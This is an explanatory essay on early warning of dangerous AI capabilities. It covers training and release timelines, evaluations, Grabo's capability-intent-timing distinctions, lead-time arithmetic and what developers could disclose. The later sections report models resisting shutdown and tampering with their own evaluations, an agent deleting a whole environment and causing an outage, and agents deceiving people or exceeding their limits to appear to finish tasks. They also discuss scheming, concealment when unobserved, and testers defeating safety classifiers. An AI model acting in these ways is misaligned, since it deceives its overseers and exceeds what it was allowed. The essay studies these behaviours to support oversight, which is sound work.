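# Early warning of dangerous AI capabilities: what developers know that outsiders do not

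## What an early warning is and what it has to achieve

An early warning is a message about a coming danger that reaches someone able to act while there is still time. Governments have long run early warning systems for storms and floods. In artificial intelligence, the concern is a dangerous capability, meaning something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in the software that hospitals and banks run on, or helping someone make a biological weapon. A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable systems. Their staff see the danger first because they test and use each new system for weeks or months before the public gets it, but the people who would have to respond, such as the maintainers of the vulnerable software or health ministry officials, mostly work elsewhere.

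### How a frontier model comes into being

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Developers first pre-train it by running enormous amounts of text, code and other material through a neural network, which gradually gets better at predicting what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers give the model worked examples to imitate, set it tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. They usually alternate this with testing until they are satisfied with the results.

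Few developers publish how long each stage of training takes. One exception is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released the training logs of six open models. Post-training the largest took 13.3 days, excluding pauses between stages, and concentrated on long tasks in which the model uses tools such as a search engine or a code sandbox. An attacker would want a model with much the same skills. If the leading companies' schedules are at all similar (they may well be longer), a model's dangerous abilities could change within two weeks, and a test from the start of post-training would be a poor guide to the finished model.

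The developer then deploys the model internally, and staff use it to write code and do research while testing continues. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this period at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which staff had from 24 February 2026 and the company announced on 7 April. For GPT-5, Delaney and colleagues could establish only that an outside evaluator had three weeks' access before the launch. Some models may never be released. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release.

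Developers often release a model to a small group before everyone else. In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the US administration had approved, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. A developer can also run a limited and a general release at the same time. Anthropic has released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and goes to a few trusted partners.

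Most outsiders first hear of a model when its developer announces one of these releases. A few organisations see it somewhat earlier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the US Department of Commerce, had agreements for pre-release access with five developers by May 2026 and had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Private evaluators get a few weeks. SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risk, got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and produced its final report on 13 November, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The model was released to the public on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio got access and four days after the final report. This timing does not look unusual, as *Expanding External Access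 To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found no frontier company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, the minimum under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Regulators are beginning to look at earlier stages of a model's development. California requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. But Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the law does not specify what developers must disclose about the models themselves. Developers often keep even the order of their development stages private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) counted only seven that disclose it.

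### Evaluations, thresholds and safety frameworks

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a policy or law requires action. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

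OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for both biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The company then applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet and released the model. Crossing a threshold therefore does not necessarily stop a release. It also does not automatically warn anyone outside the company. Developers usually publish such findings in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a launch, so someone who relies on the card learns of the crossing at about the time the model reaches customers.

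### Where the term entered AI safety

The term "early warning" entered AI safety in May 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing general-purpose models for their potential to cause harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind announced the paper in a post by lead author Shevlane (2023), *An early warning system for novel AI risks*.

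"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations would establish what a model could do in nine areas, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and copying itself onto other computers. Alignment evaluations would establish whether the model was inclined to use those abilities harmfully. Writers on military intelligence had long made a similar distinction between capability and intent. The paper recommended that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it misbehaved.

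Early warning starts before the training run. A developer planning a large new model already has weaker ones from previous runs and from small experiments done in preparation for the new one. It can test those, forecast how the planned model will score, and then repeat the tests at regular intervals during training. If the results are worrying enough, the developer delays or pauses the run, then changes its training methods or settles for a smaller model.

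Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that early warnings could miss some abilities. Some appear only at larger scale, so testing weaker models doesn't reveal them. Others go unnoticed in a model that people already have. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance.

The proposal also called for developers to report results to regulators, outside researchers and one another. But news of a strong result might push rivals to rush their own releases. As one possible policy, it suggested that developers tell one another only that a model had passed certain high thresholds, and wait until deployment to share more. This would protect commercial secrets and perhaps slow a race. If developers also waited until deployment to share details with the people who have to defend against the model, those people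 would lose the weeks of preparation that a warning is supposed to provide.

### From signal to action

Most of the responses in the 2023 scheme, such as pausing, retraining or restricting the release, are for the developer or a regulator to carry out. The scheme offers far fewer for a software maintainer or a hospital. Disaster agencies define a warning system more broadly. *Early warning system*, an entry by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), includes knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond to it. According to the entry, a failure in any one of these could cause the whole system to fail. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) likewise calls a warning system effective only when it "is acted upon".

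For AI it helps to lay the same idea out as a chain of events:

1. Something happens. A model in post-training starts to write working attacks on real software.
2. Someone notices, because a test or a log happens to cover that ability.
3. Someone interprets it, and decides that the result reflects a real danger and is no quirk of the test.
4. Someone passes it on to the people who can do something about it.
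5. Those people act.

Each step after the first can fail, and a failure at any one makes the work on the others useless. Suppose, for illustration, that noticing, interpreting, passing on and acting each succeed 90% of the time, independently of one another. The chain then succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66 of the time, or about two times in three. If passing on works only 20% of the time because nobody has settled whom to call, the chain can succeed at most 20% of the time, even if the other three steps never fail. A developer in that position would gain far more from drawing up a contact list than from improving its tests.

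A text from EIRD, the Spanish initials of the United Nations' disaster-reduction strategy, describes flood warnings that people received after the flood and warning systems that did not reach those at risk.

SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra produced an early warning that led directly to a fix. The testers tried an early variant with one layer of safeguards switched off and found that it rarely refused requests to help evade screening, which earlier models in a comparable state had refused. They told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full safeguards had refused all along. Few steps were needed because OpenAI both received the warning and could fix the problem before launch. Warnings about flaws in other people's software are harder to act on.

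### Lead time

A chain can hold at every link and still deliver too late. The definition in PrepareCenter's *Early Warning Systems*, a disaster-preparedness resource, has people acting "in sufficient time to reduce the possibility of harm or loss", and what counts as sufficient depends on the response. Lead time is the time between a warning and the arrival of the danger it is about. Response time is how long the protective measure takes. The comparison is a subtraction:

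margin = lead time − response time

A warning is useful for a given response only if the margin is zero or more.

Suppose a developer tells the maintainers of widely used software that its new model finds serious flaws in their code, and that attackers will have an equally good model in six weeks. Writing, testing and installing the patches takes twelve weeks. The margin is 6 − 12 = −6 weeks, so attackers have such a model for six weeks while some of the flaws are still open.

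The rule applies to each response separately, which makes it a little less strict. Six weeks' warning is more than enough for a measure that takes two weeks, such as disconnecting the most exposed machines from the internet. If the maintainers patch at a steady pace, starting with the most important systems, they will have finished half the work when the danger arrives. To use warnings well, a defender therefore needs to know in advance roughly how long each available measure takes.

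Delays earlier in the chain reduce the lead time. Suppose the model could already find the flaws ten weeks before the danger arrived. The developer took one week to run the right test, two to convince itself that the result was real, and one to find and brief the maintainers, which left them 10 − (1 + 2 + 1) = 6 weeks. Even if these steps had taken no time, the maintainers would have had ten weeks, two fewer than they needed. Making up the other two weeks would require a warning issued before the model has the ability, quicker patching, or a later arrival of the danger, for example because the developer holds the model back.

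Delaying a model's release helps only to the extent that the developer controls when the danger arrives. A rival may release something equally capable in the meantime. The danger can also arrive before any release, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Thieves may steal the model, an employee may misuse it, or the model itself may pursue goals nobody intended. METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use, whereas most safety policies had concentrated on the weeks before public release. A warning timed to public release can come too late. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks after two models it was still testing played a part in a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits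 Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

Actual notice periods look short beside the twelve weeks in the example. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* that an earlier draft had 90 days and that many companies wanted less. Thirty days' notice is 54 days short of twelve weeks, while 90 would have left six to spare. The real shortfall could be smaller, because the 30 days end when the other partners receive the model, and attackers may not get it until a later general release. It could also be larger, because the notice goes to the government, and the maintainers' twelve weeks begin only when the warning reaches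 them.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how quickly that would happen. The administration finalised its framework for the scheme in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

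## Telling warnings of capability, intent and timing apart

A warning of capability is a warning that something harmful has become, or will become, possible. A warning of intent is a warning that a person, group, state or AI system means to do the harm. A warning of timing is about when a capability will arrive or an attack will happen. Each requires different evidence, often held by different organisations. For example, when a developer gives the US government early access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, officials learn that certain attacks have become possible, but not whether anyone is planning one or for what date.

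*Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) is the classic military manual on these distinctions. Cynthia Grabo specialised in warning for the US government from 1949 until 1980, and wrote the original version as a classified textbook in the early 1970s.

### Intentions versus capabilities

An old military rule tells intelligence officers to estimate what an enemy can do and leave aside what he intends. Grabo traces the rule to the needs of field commanders, who have to be ready for anything the opposing force could do and may lose the battle by guessing at its plans. In November 1950, US and allied troops in Korea advanced towards the Chinese border without preparing for a Chinese offensive, because their leaders presumed that China did not intend to intervene. The Chinese offensive that followed was nearly a disaster for those troops.

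Grabo accepts the rule for the battlefield but finds it inadequate for a government, which expects its intelligence services to work out what other states are going to do. She also disputes its premise that analysts can measure capabilities quite accurately but can only guess at intentions. Chinese deployments to Manchuria before the 1950 offensive were probably at least double most estimates of the time. In Vietnam and Laos, captured documents and prisoners sometimes revealed Communist plans for a whole season, but analysts struggled to tell whether the units had the supplies to carry them out.

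Capability is also evidence of intent. A large military build-up is expensive, and states rarely pay for one without expecting to use it, so Grabo thinks an extraordinary build-up is often the most important single sign that an attack is coming. Her example is the German high command in the spring of 1944, looking across the Channel at the Allied forces in Britain. It would have been absurd for the Germans to conclude that the Allies had a tremendous capability but unknowable intentions.

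An intention to attack can be real even if no attack follows. In October 1962 the United States did not attack the Soviet missile bases in Cuba, but only because the Soviet Union, expecting an attack, agreed to remove the missiles. Anyone who scored warnings only by whether an attack took place would count a Soviet warning of a US attack that autumn as a false alarm.

### Why the date is the weakest part of a warning

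Grabo found that evidence often gets worse as an attack gets closer, though people tend to expect the opposite. Moving an army and its supplies to a border takes weeks or months and is almost impossible to hide completely. Once they are in place, outsiders rarely see the remaining steps, such as staff conferences, inspections, handing out ammunition and the final order. An analyst who relies on the latest reports may notice a lull just before the attack and conclude that the danger has eased.

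Timing is also the easiest part of a plan to change. Once troops are in position, a commander needs to give the order only a few hours ahead, and can usually postpone even a major operation without much difficulty. Grabo cites figures from a 1969 manuscript by Barton Whaley on 162 military operations that had a planned date. About 44% started late, 5% started early and 51% kept to schedule. Weather and administrative problems caused most of the delays. A spy who accurately reported the planned date of every operation would therefore have been wrong about the actual date almost half the time.

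The Dutch had such a spy in Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence. He told their military attaché in Berlin about nearly every date that Hitler set for attacking in the west, beginning with 12 November 1939. Grabo repeats a count of 29 postponements, which would mean that Hitler set 30 dates and kept only one, 10 May 1940. Oster gave a week's notice of that attack and there was plenty of other evidence, but the Dutch did not even put their forces on alert. The Belgians, who had also received numerous warnings, put theirs on alert.

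Oster's warning of intent stayed correct for six months, but nearly all his warnings of timing were wrong. The wrong dates seem to have led the Dutch to distrust the rest of his reports. US analysts had the same problem in the autumn of 1969, when they forecast a North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos for eight weeks in a row. They then dropped the forecast because readers had begun to question it, although the analysts still believed it. They renewed it in January, and the offensive came in mid-February.

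Grabo ranks an analyst's judgments by reliability. The most reliable is whether the adversary is preparing to attack, followed by whether he has finished preparing, and then when he will finish. The least reliable is the date of the attack, which she calls a guess. If policymakers press for a date, she advises giving them a range and explaining why it is uncertain. However, her worked examples are all attacks that took place. To know how often a build-up misleads, one would also have to count the build-ups that didn't lead to an attack.

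### Grades of warning and the wait for certainty

Intelligence services also grade warnings by how near and how clear the danger is. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, describes three grades:

- **Strategic warning** rests on high-level political and strategic evidence that an adversary is preparing for war.
- **Operational warning**, also called ambiguous warning, comes when analysts can see the military preparations themselves.
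- **Tactical warning**, also called unambiguous warning, should come in the last days, when war is clearly about to begin.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, there were warnings of capability, intent and timing. American and British intelligence services warned their governments three months ahead, troops then massed near the border, and on 19 February, five days before the invasion, field hospitals were going up there. The invasion still surprised Germany and France, which had refused to believe that Putin was serious. The troops were visible to everyone, so the two countries had misjudged his intent.

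Writers use these terms differently. Grabo reserves "tactical" for warning of attackers who are already on the move, which is a matter for radar operators and front-line commanders. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found contradictory uses of the terms across the literature and recommends phasing out "strategic" and "tactical" warning. The US military recently began using "warning of war" and "warning of attack". This seems closer to separating intent from timing, though Copple thinks it still leaves room for wishful thinking.

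Copple mainly argues that military plans should not depend on an unambiguous warning. Before the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, Israel counted on 48 hours of clear notice, enough to call up its reserves and move them to the border. Its intelligence officers believed that Egypt would not go to war without long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles. They watched Egyptian airfields in particular, because Egyptian doctrine called for any war to open with a bombing campaign. But Egypt had abandoned that plan because it expected to lose too many aircraft, and had decided to send ground forces across the Suez Canal instead. Its army had held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, so the massing troops looked routine. Two days before the attack, it also announced that 20,000 reservists were going home. Israel recognised the danger only on 5 October. It called up part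 of its reserves on the morning of the 6th, the day the war began, although it had planned to call them up at least two days before a war.

The US Navy issued a war warning ten days before the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor. Copple argues that the two commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Kimmel and General Short, had enough information to act but waited for more. This is easier to say in hindsight, because the Navy had warned of a Japanese move "in any direction" and its analysts in Hawaii expected the target to be British Malaya. The commanders had a fairly good warning of Japan's intent but very little information about where or when it would attack.

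Copple concludes that planners should act on ambiguous warning, judging by an adversary's posture and readiness for war. The two case studies show how badly waiting can go, but not how often a country that acted earlier would have mobilised for nothing, which matters a great deal when choosing warning levels.

### Asking the three questions about AI

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies a standard formula from security analysis to AI, threat = intent × capability. This rule of thumb is useful because a change in either factor changes the threat. In Grabo's cases, the armies were mostly in place already, and the difficult question was whether a government had decided to use them. With AI, capability often changes faster than intent. The Federation's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) describes AI in cyberattacks as adding capability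 to existing malicious intent.

Suppose that 1,000 criminal groups want to break into hospital networks, and a new model raises the number with the skill to do it from 20 to 200. The groups' intent has not changed, so a hospital watching for signs of new hostility would see none. In cybersecurity, a warning of capability is therefore often enough to act on. Such a warning is less conclusive for biological weapons, because presumably far fewer people want to use them, but the possible harm is so large that few governments would wait to identify a suspect before acting.

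| Question | Evidence | Who is likely to have it first | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm possible? | Test results, accidents during internal use, trends across successive models | The developer, then evaluators with early access | Lasting measures that work against any attacker, such as patching software, screening orders for synthetic DNA or restricting the model |
| Does someone mean to do it? | Requests to a model, purchases, intercepted messages, threats | The developer for its own users, police and intelligence agencies for most other people | Measures aimed at particular people or targets, such as closing accounts, opening an investigation or guarding a likely victim |
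| When? | Forecasts, release plans, rivals' progress, an attacker's last preparations | Each developer for its own plans, intelligence agencies for an attacker's | Expensive temporary measures, such as round-the-clock staffing, disconnecting systems or delaying a launch |

The responses differ mainly in how long a defender can sustain them. A patch stays in place even if the attack comes three months late, but a hospital can't keep its computers off the internet indefinitely. A defender whose warning describes a capability but gives no date should therefore start with the lasting measures and save the temporary ones for later.

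No single organisation is likely to have all the evidence. A developer may know that its model can help with a certain attack but not that an intelligence agency is following a group that wants to carry one out, and the agency may underestimate the model. In 1941 the US Navy withheld from Army intelligence in Hawaii both its war warning and its discovery that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes. Army intelligence went on treating sabotage as the most likely danger. Both services had orders to protect their sources by telling as few people as possible. Developers and agencies have similar reasons for secrecy today.

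A warning can at least keep the three judgments apart. A developer might write to a software maintainer:

> Our new model produced working attacks on your product in seven of ten attempts. We have no evidence that anyone is planning such an attack, but we can see only our own users. We expect attackers to have a comparable model in three to nine months.

If nine months pass without an attack, the third sentence may be wrong, but the first is still true and the maintainer still has flaws to fix. If the developer had written only that attacks were likely by the summer, a summer without any would have made its next warning harder to believe.

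### How far the military comparison holds

A build-up, Grabo's best sign of intent, is mostly unreliable in AI development. An army massed on a border has few uses besides attack, but a company builds a more capable model mainly to sell it, and the skill of finding software flaws helps engineers fix them as well as attackers exploit them. A build-up reveals more when it is specific, for example if a group buys laboratory equipment, opens accounts under false names and keeps asking about one pathogen. Developers have their own methods for detecting such users.

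Even an actual break-in can leave the attacker's intent unclear. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), the same intrusion may serve espionage or sabotage, and the attacker may not have decided which. The paper speculates that defenders could one day capture an AI agent that makes such decisions and question it. But if the attackers can quickly update the agent, its answers would reveal little about what they will do next. For states, leaders' statements are an older source of evidence, and an essay in War on the Rocks argues that US intelligence should give them more weight as indicators of intent.

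Timing ought to be easier to predict for AI than for war in one respect. AI abilities have tended to grow with computing power and better training methods, so forecasters can extend the trend. They could not do this for Hitler's attacks, because he could postpone them. But the AI trend at best gives the date when some company first has a model with a given capability. When attackers get such a model depends on people's decisions: when the company releases it and with what safeguards, whether someone steals it, and whether a rival publishes something similar.

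Developers can reschedule those decisions, just as attackers can reschedule attacks. The preparations also follow Grabo's pattern, since a large data centre takes a long time to build and is hard to hide, while the last tests and the decision to launch happen inside the company. OpenAI's two-week pause in some model development in the summer of 2026 could have made a previously correct outside forecast wrong. Whaley's percentages come from battles and can't be applied precisely to product launches, but they are still a reason to treat even a developer's own release date as provisional.

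It therefore makes sense to forecast the two steps separately, as ranges. Suppose a capability will first appear in 8 to 16 weeks and reach attackers 4 to 24 weeks after that. The lead time is then 12 to 40 weeks. If patching takes 12 weeks, the margin is 0 to 28 weeks. Maintainers who plan around the midpoint of the lead time, 26 weeks, would think they have 14 weeks to spare. If they wait that long to start, they will finish late whenever attackers get the capability in less than 26 weeks.

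The arrival of a capability is also harder to recognise than an attack. By 11 May 1940, nobody could dispute that Germany had invaded the Netherlands. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that capability thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people argue over their significance as events unfold. It recommends tracking indicators, which are observable signs, chosen in advance, that a danger has become more likely, but it advises against committing to a particular response beforehand. Safety frameworks do make such commitments. The Dutch case supports making them, because a government that has already agreed how to respond to a certain warning has less opportunity to decide against acting after several false alarms.

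### What "intent" can mean for an AI system

An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, might also cause harm that no person intended. One argument for expecting this, described by the Federation of American Scientists, is that systems with very different goals may take similar steps, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being shut down, because those steps help with almost any goal. In controlled tests, some models have resisted shutdown or tampered with their own evaluation. Critics reply that many of these tests use artificial situations or prompts that encourage such behavior. They want researchers to distinguish what a model can do under special conditions from what it is likely to do unprompted.

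Some analysts prefer not to speak of intent. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed three experts about recognising an AI system that had escaped human control, and all three doubted that intent was a workable basis for detection. One said that observers can see behaviour but not goals. Another noted that scientists have not established whether current systems have goals in the human sense. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) similarly measures what a system does under a stated test procedure, without inferring intent or drives. According to Defense One (2026), US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment also treats AI less as a discrete actor than it does China or terrorist groups.

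This caution also has a practical reason. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was instructed to make a routine change. It chose to delete and rebuild the whole environment as the most efficient way to do so, causing a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues note that the incident set off no standard security alarm. The agent had legitimate access and, as far as anyone can tell, no hostile purpose, so an analyst looking for one would have found nothing to report.

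Analysts can measure a tendency instead. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) treats it as settled that language models can deceive strategically and examines when they will. Bollinger and colleagues adapt a formula that expresses such a tendency as a probability, p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour of interest, π is the situation, which a tester can vary, and θ is the system's hidden properties, which stay fixed. Suppose an agent conceals a failed task in 1 of 200 runs when told that a person will check its work, and in 20 of 200 when told that nobody will. The probability rises from 0.5% to 10%, and analysts can report that increase without settling whether the agent wants anything.

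Such figures apply only to the situations tested. They may be too low if the model behaves better when it detects a test, much as Israel's analysts were falsely reassured by exercises that Egypt had staged for them to see.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* builds on the method that Grabo taught. It lists seven behaviours to watch for and separates the theoretical possibility of each from documented evidence that it is occurring. An investigator could find some of these behaviours, such as an unauthorised attempt to get more access, in a system's records. The paper defines another, "scheming", as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. To report scheming, an investigator still has to infer the system's intent from what it did.

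When there is no trusted measurement of how a model tends to behave, a developer can fall back on the field commander's rule and prepare for what the model can do. Shevlane and colleagues applied the same rule in their 2023 proposal. The rule becomes less helpful as models improve, because more of them will count as highly dangerous. A developer that still wants to deploy some of them will need good evidence of how they tend to behave.

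## What developers know before anyone else

Most of the evidence for an early warning starts out in a company's ordinary records: test scores, training schedules, incident reports and logs of what people ask a model to do. The table lists the main kinds. The periods in the third column are rough and probably too short, because outsiders can measure how long a secret lasted only after someone reveals it.

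| What the developer has | What it warns of | How long it usually stays private | Outsiders who may see it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models and their test results | Capability | Six weeks to six months in the best-documented cases, indefinitely if the model never comes out | Private evaluators and government testers, mostly in the last weeks before release |
| Test results with safeguards removed | Capability in the hands of a thief, or of a user who gets round the safeguards | Until the system card, if the developer includes them | A few evaluators |
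| Planned training runs and release dates | Timing | Until the company announces them | Hardly anyone |
| How far AI speeds up the company's own research | Timing of every later capability | Months, and longer for the details | METR, at Anthropic |
| Accidents and near misses | What a model can do and how it tends to behave | Days or weeks if the law requires a report or an outsider suffers, otherwise indefinitely | Regulators, and evaluators whom the company chooses to tell |
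| Security breaches | Timing, because a thief need not wait for a release | No usual period | Investigators whom the company calls in |
| Records of use | Intent, and in the case of staff, the pace of research | Mostly for good | Police, in selected cases |

### Models and test results

Companies sometimes reveal that a model exists long before outsiders can use it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that mentioned an internal "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that the company had no plan to release it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training Model 2 in July and completed two more models by October. The public therefore heard of Model 2 within about six weeks of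 the end of its training. But a name and a rough ranking are of little use to a software maintainer, who needs to know which attacks the model can carry out.

OpenAI gave more specific notice of GPT-6 Astra. On 18 August it disclosed that the upcoming model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it confirmed that Astra had reached the critical threshold and said it would release the model broadly soon, but would initially limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Two weeks is enough time to disconnect exposed machines but far too little to complete a twelve-week patching programme.

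Tests with safeguards removed measure what someone could do with a stolen copy of a model, which ordinary test scores do not. Suppose a model completes 2% of a set of attack tasks with its safeguards on, as an ordinary customer would use it, and 60% with them off, as a thief could use it. The difference shows how much depends on the safeguards. Outsiders have sometimes tested the safeguards too. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and US government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers. The testers found ways to defeat the classifiers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

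### Plans and the pace of research

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters on 8 September 2026 that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. This was unusually early notice, 11 days into the training run.

Outsiders find it hard to check such dates. In late November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, notes that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That makes the prospectus better verification than a press release, though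 still weak.

Outsiders cannot work out a company's progress from the size of its data centres. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. He said that people often overestimate the figure, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

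The best outside evidence on the pace of research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to *METR* (2026), a summary on the news site Bot Mutiny. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving at about twice the old rate, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the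 acceleration.

The rate of progress affects every other warning. If a forecaster expects a capability in twelve months at the old rate, it would arrive in a little over nine months at 1.3 times that rate, six at double, and four at triple. A defender who needs six months to prepare would have about three months to spare at 1.3 times the old rate, but would be two months late at triple.

Staff surveys are a much less reliable guide. Anthropic's employees reported an average fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, according to Charnock and colleagues. Users of its best internal model later put their gain at about 12 times, The Indian Express reported, based on interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system. Both figures are well above the doubling that METR inferred from the models' scores. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, or it may help mostly with work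 that was not holding the research back.

Anthropic has since proposed regular public measurements of how much AI research its AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of all three. Regular figures would let outsiders notice a change in pace without another eleven-week visit.

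### Accidents, breaches and records of use

An accident inside a company may be the first sign of an ability that no test covered. It can also show how a model tends to behave outside tests. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the Hugging Face breach. That breach had an outside victim, but a near miss that harms nobody outside the company can stay private indefinitely, even though California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

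METR has collected incidents from published system cards, its own tests and private reports from companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) grades each incident by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and what it did to hide this. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. A company that kept its incidents to itself could have mistaken a common pattern for a problem specific to its own agents.

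The most urgent security breach would be the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Defenders would have no lead time, and the thief could try to remove the safeguards. A company has reasons to stay quiet, including embarrassment and the risk of showing other thieves how to get in, but defenders would need to hear of the theft within hours. There is much less public evidence about such breaches than about test results.

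Usage records show what customers request, which is the developer's main evidence of their intent, and how staff use an internal model. If staff delegate more of the company's research to the model, or let it run for days without supervision, progress speeds up and an accident could do more damage.

### What a company could disclose

Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of questions for developers to answer about their internal models. They count any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can use it too. Most earlier definitions covered only models that were exclusively internal, and would have left out a released model that was helping to build its successor. The questions fall into four categories:

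- Capabilities: how internal models relate to the public ones, how they score on a few public benchmarks, where their abilities differ, and what share of the company's computing for running models goes to them.
- Usage: what tasks they do, how long they work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process an expert reviews.
- Safety mitigations: how the company monitors the models, whether it has tried to fool the monitors, and how the models score on tests for misbehaviour.
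- Governance: which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it plans to do about worrying behaviour.

If a company will not answer everything, they would start with four questions: how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones, which safeguards are in place, which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, and how much of the training process people review. The first is the most useful for early warning. A software maintainer who learns that an internal model is much better than public ones at finding flaws can act on that.

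The list gives less complete warning about timing. It includes no question about planned training runs. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but gave this lower priority. That information would help in estimating lead time, because it shows how much of the time before release has already passed.

They suggest reporting every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. The second condition is essential because, with the 90-day schedule alone, the next report would come on average 45 days after a model entered use, assuming it entered at a random time. Mythos Preview was in internal use for only 42 days before Anthropic announced it.

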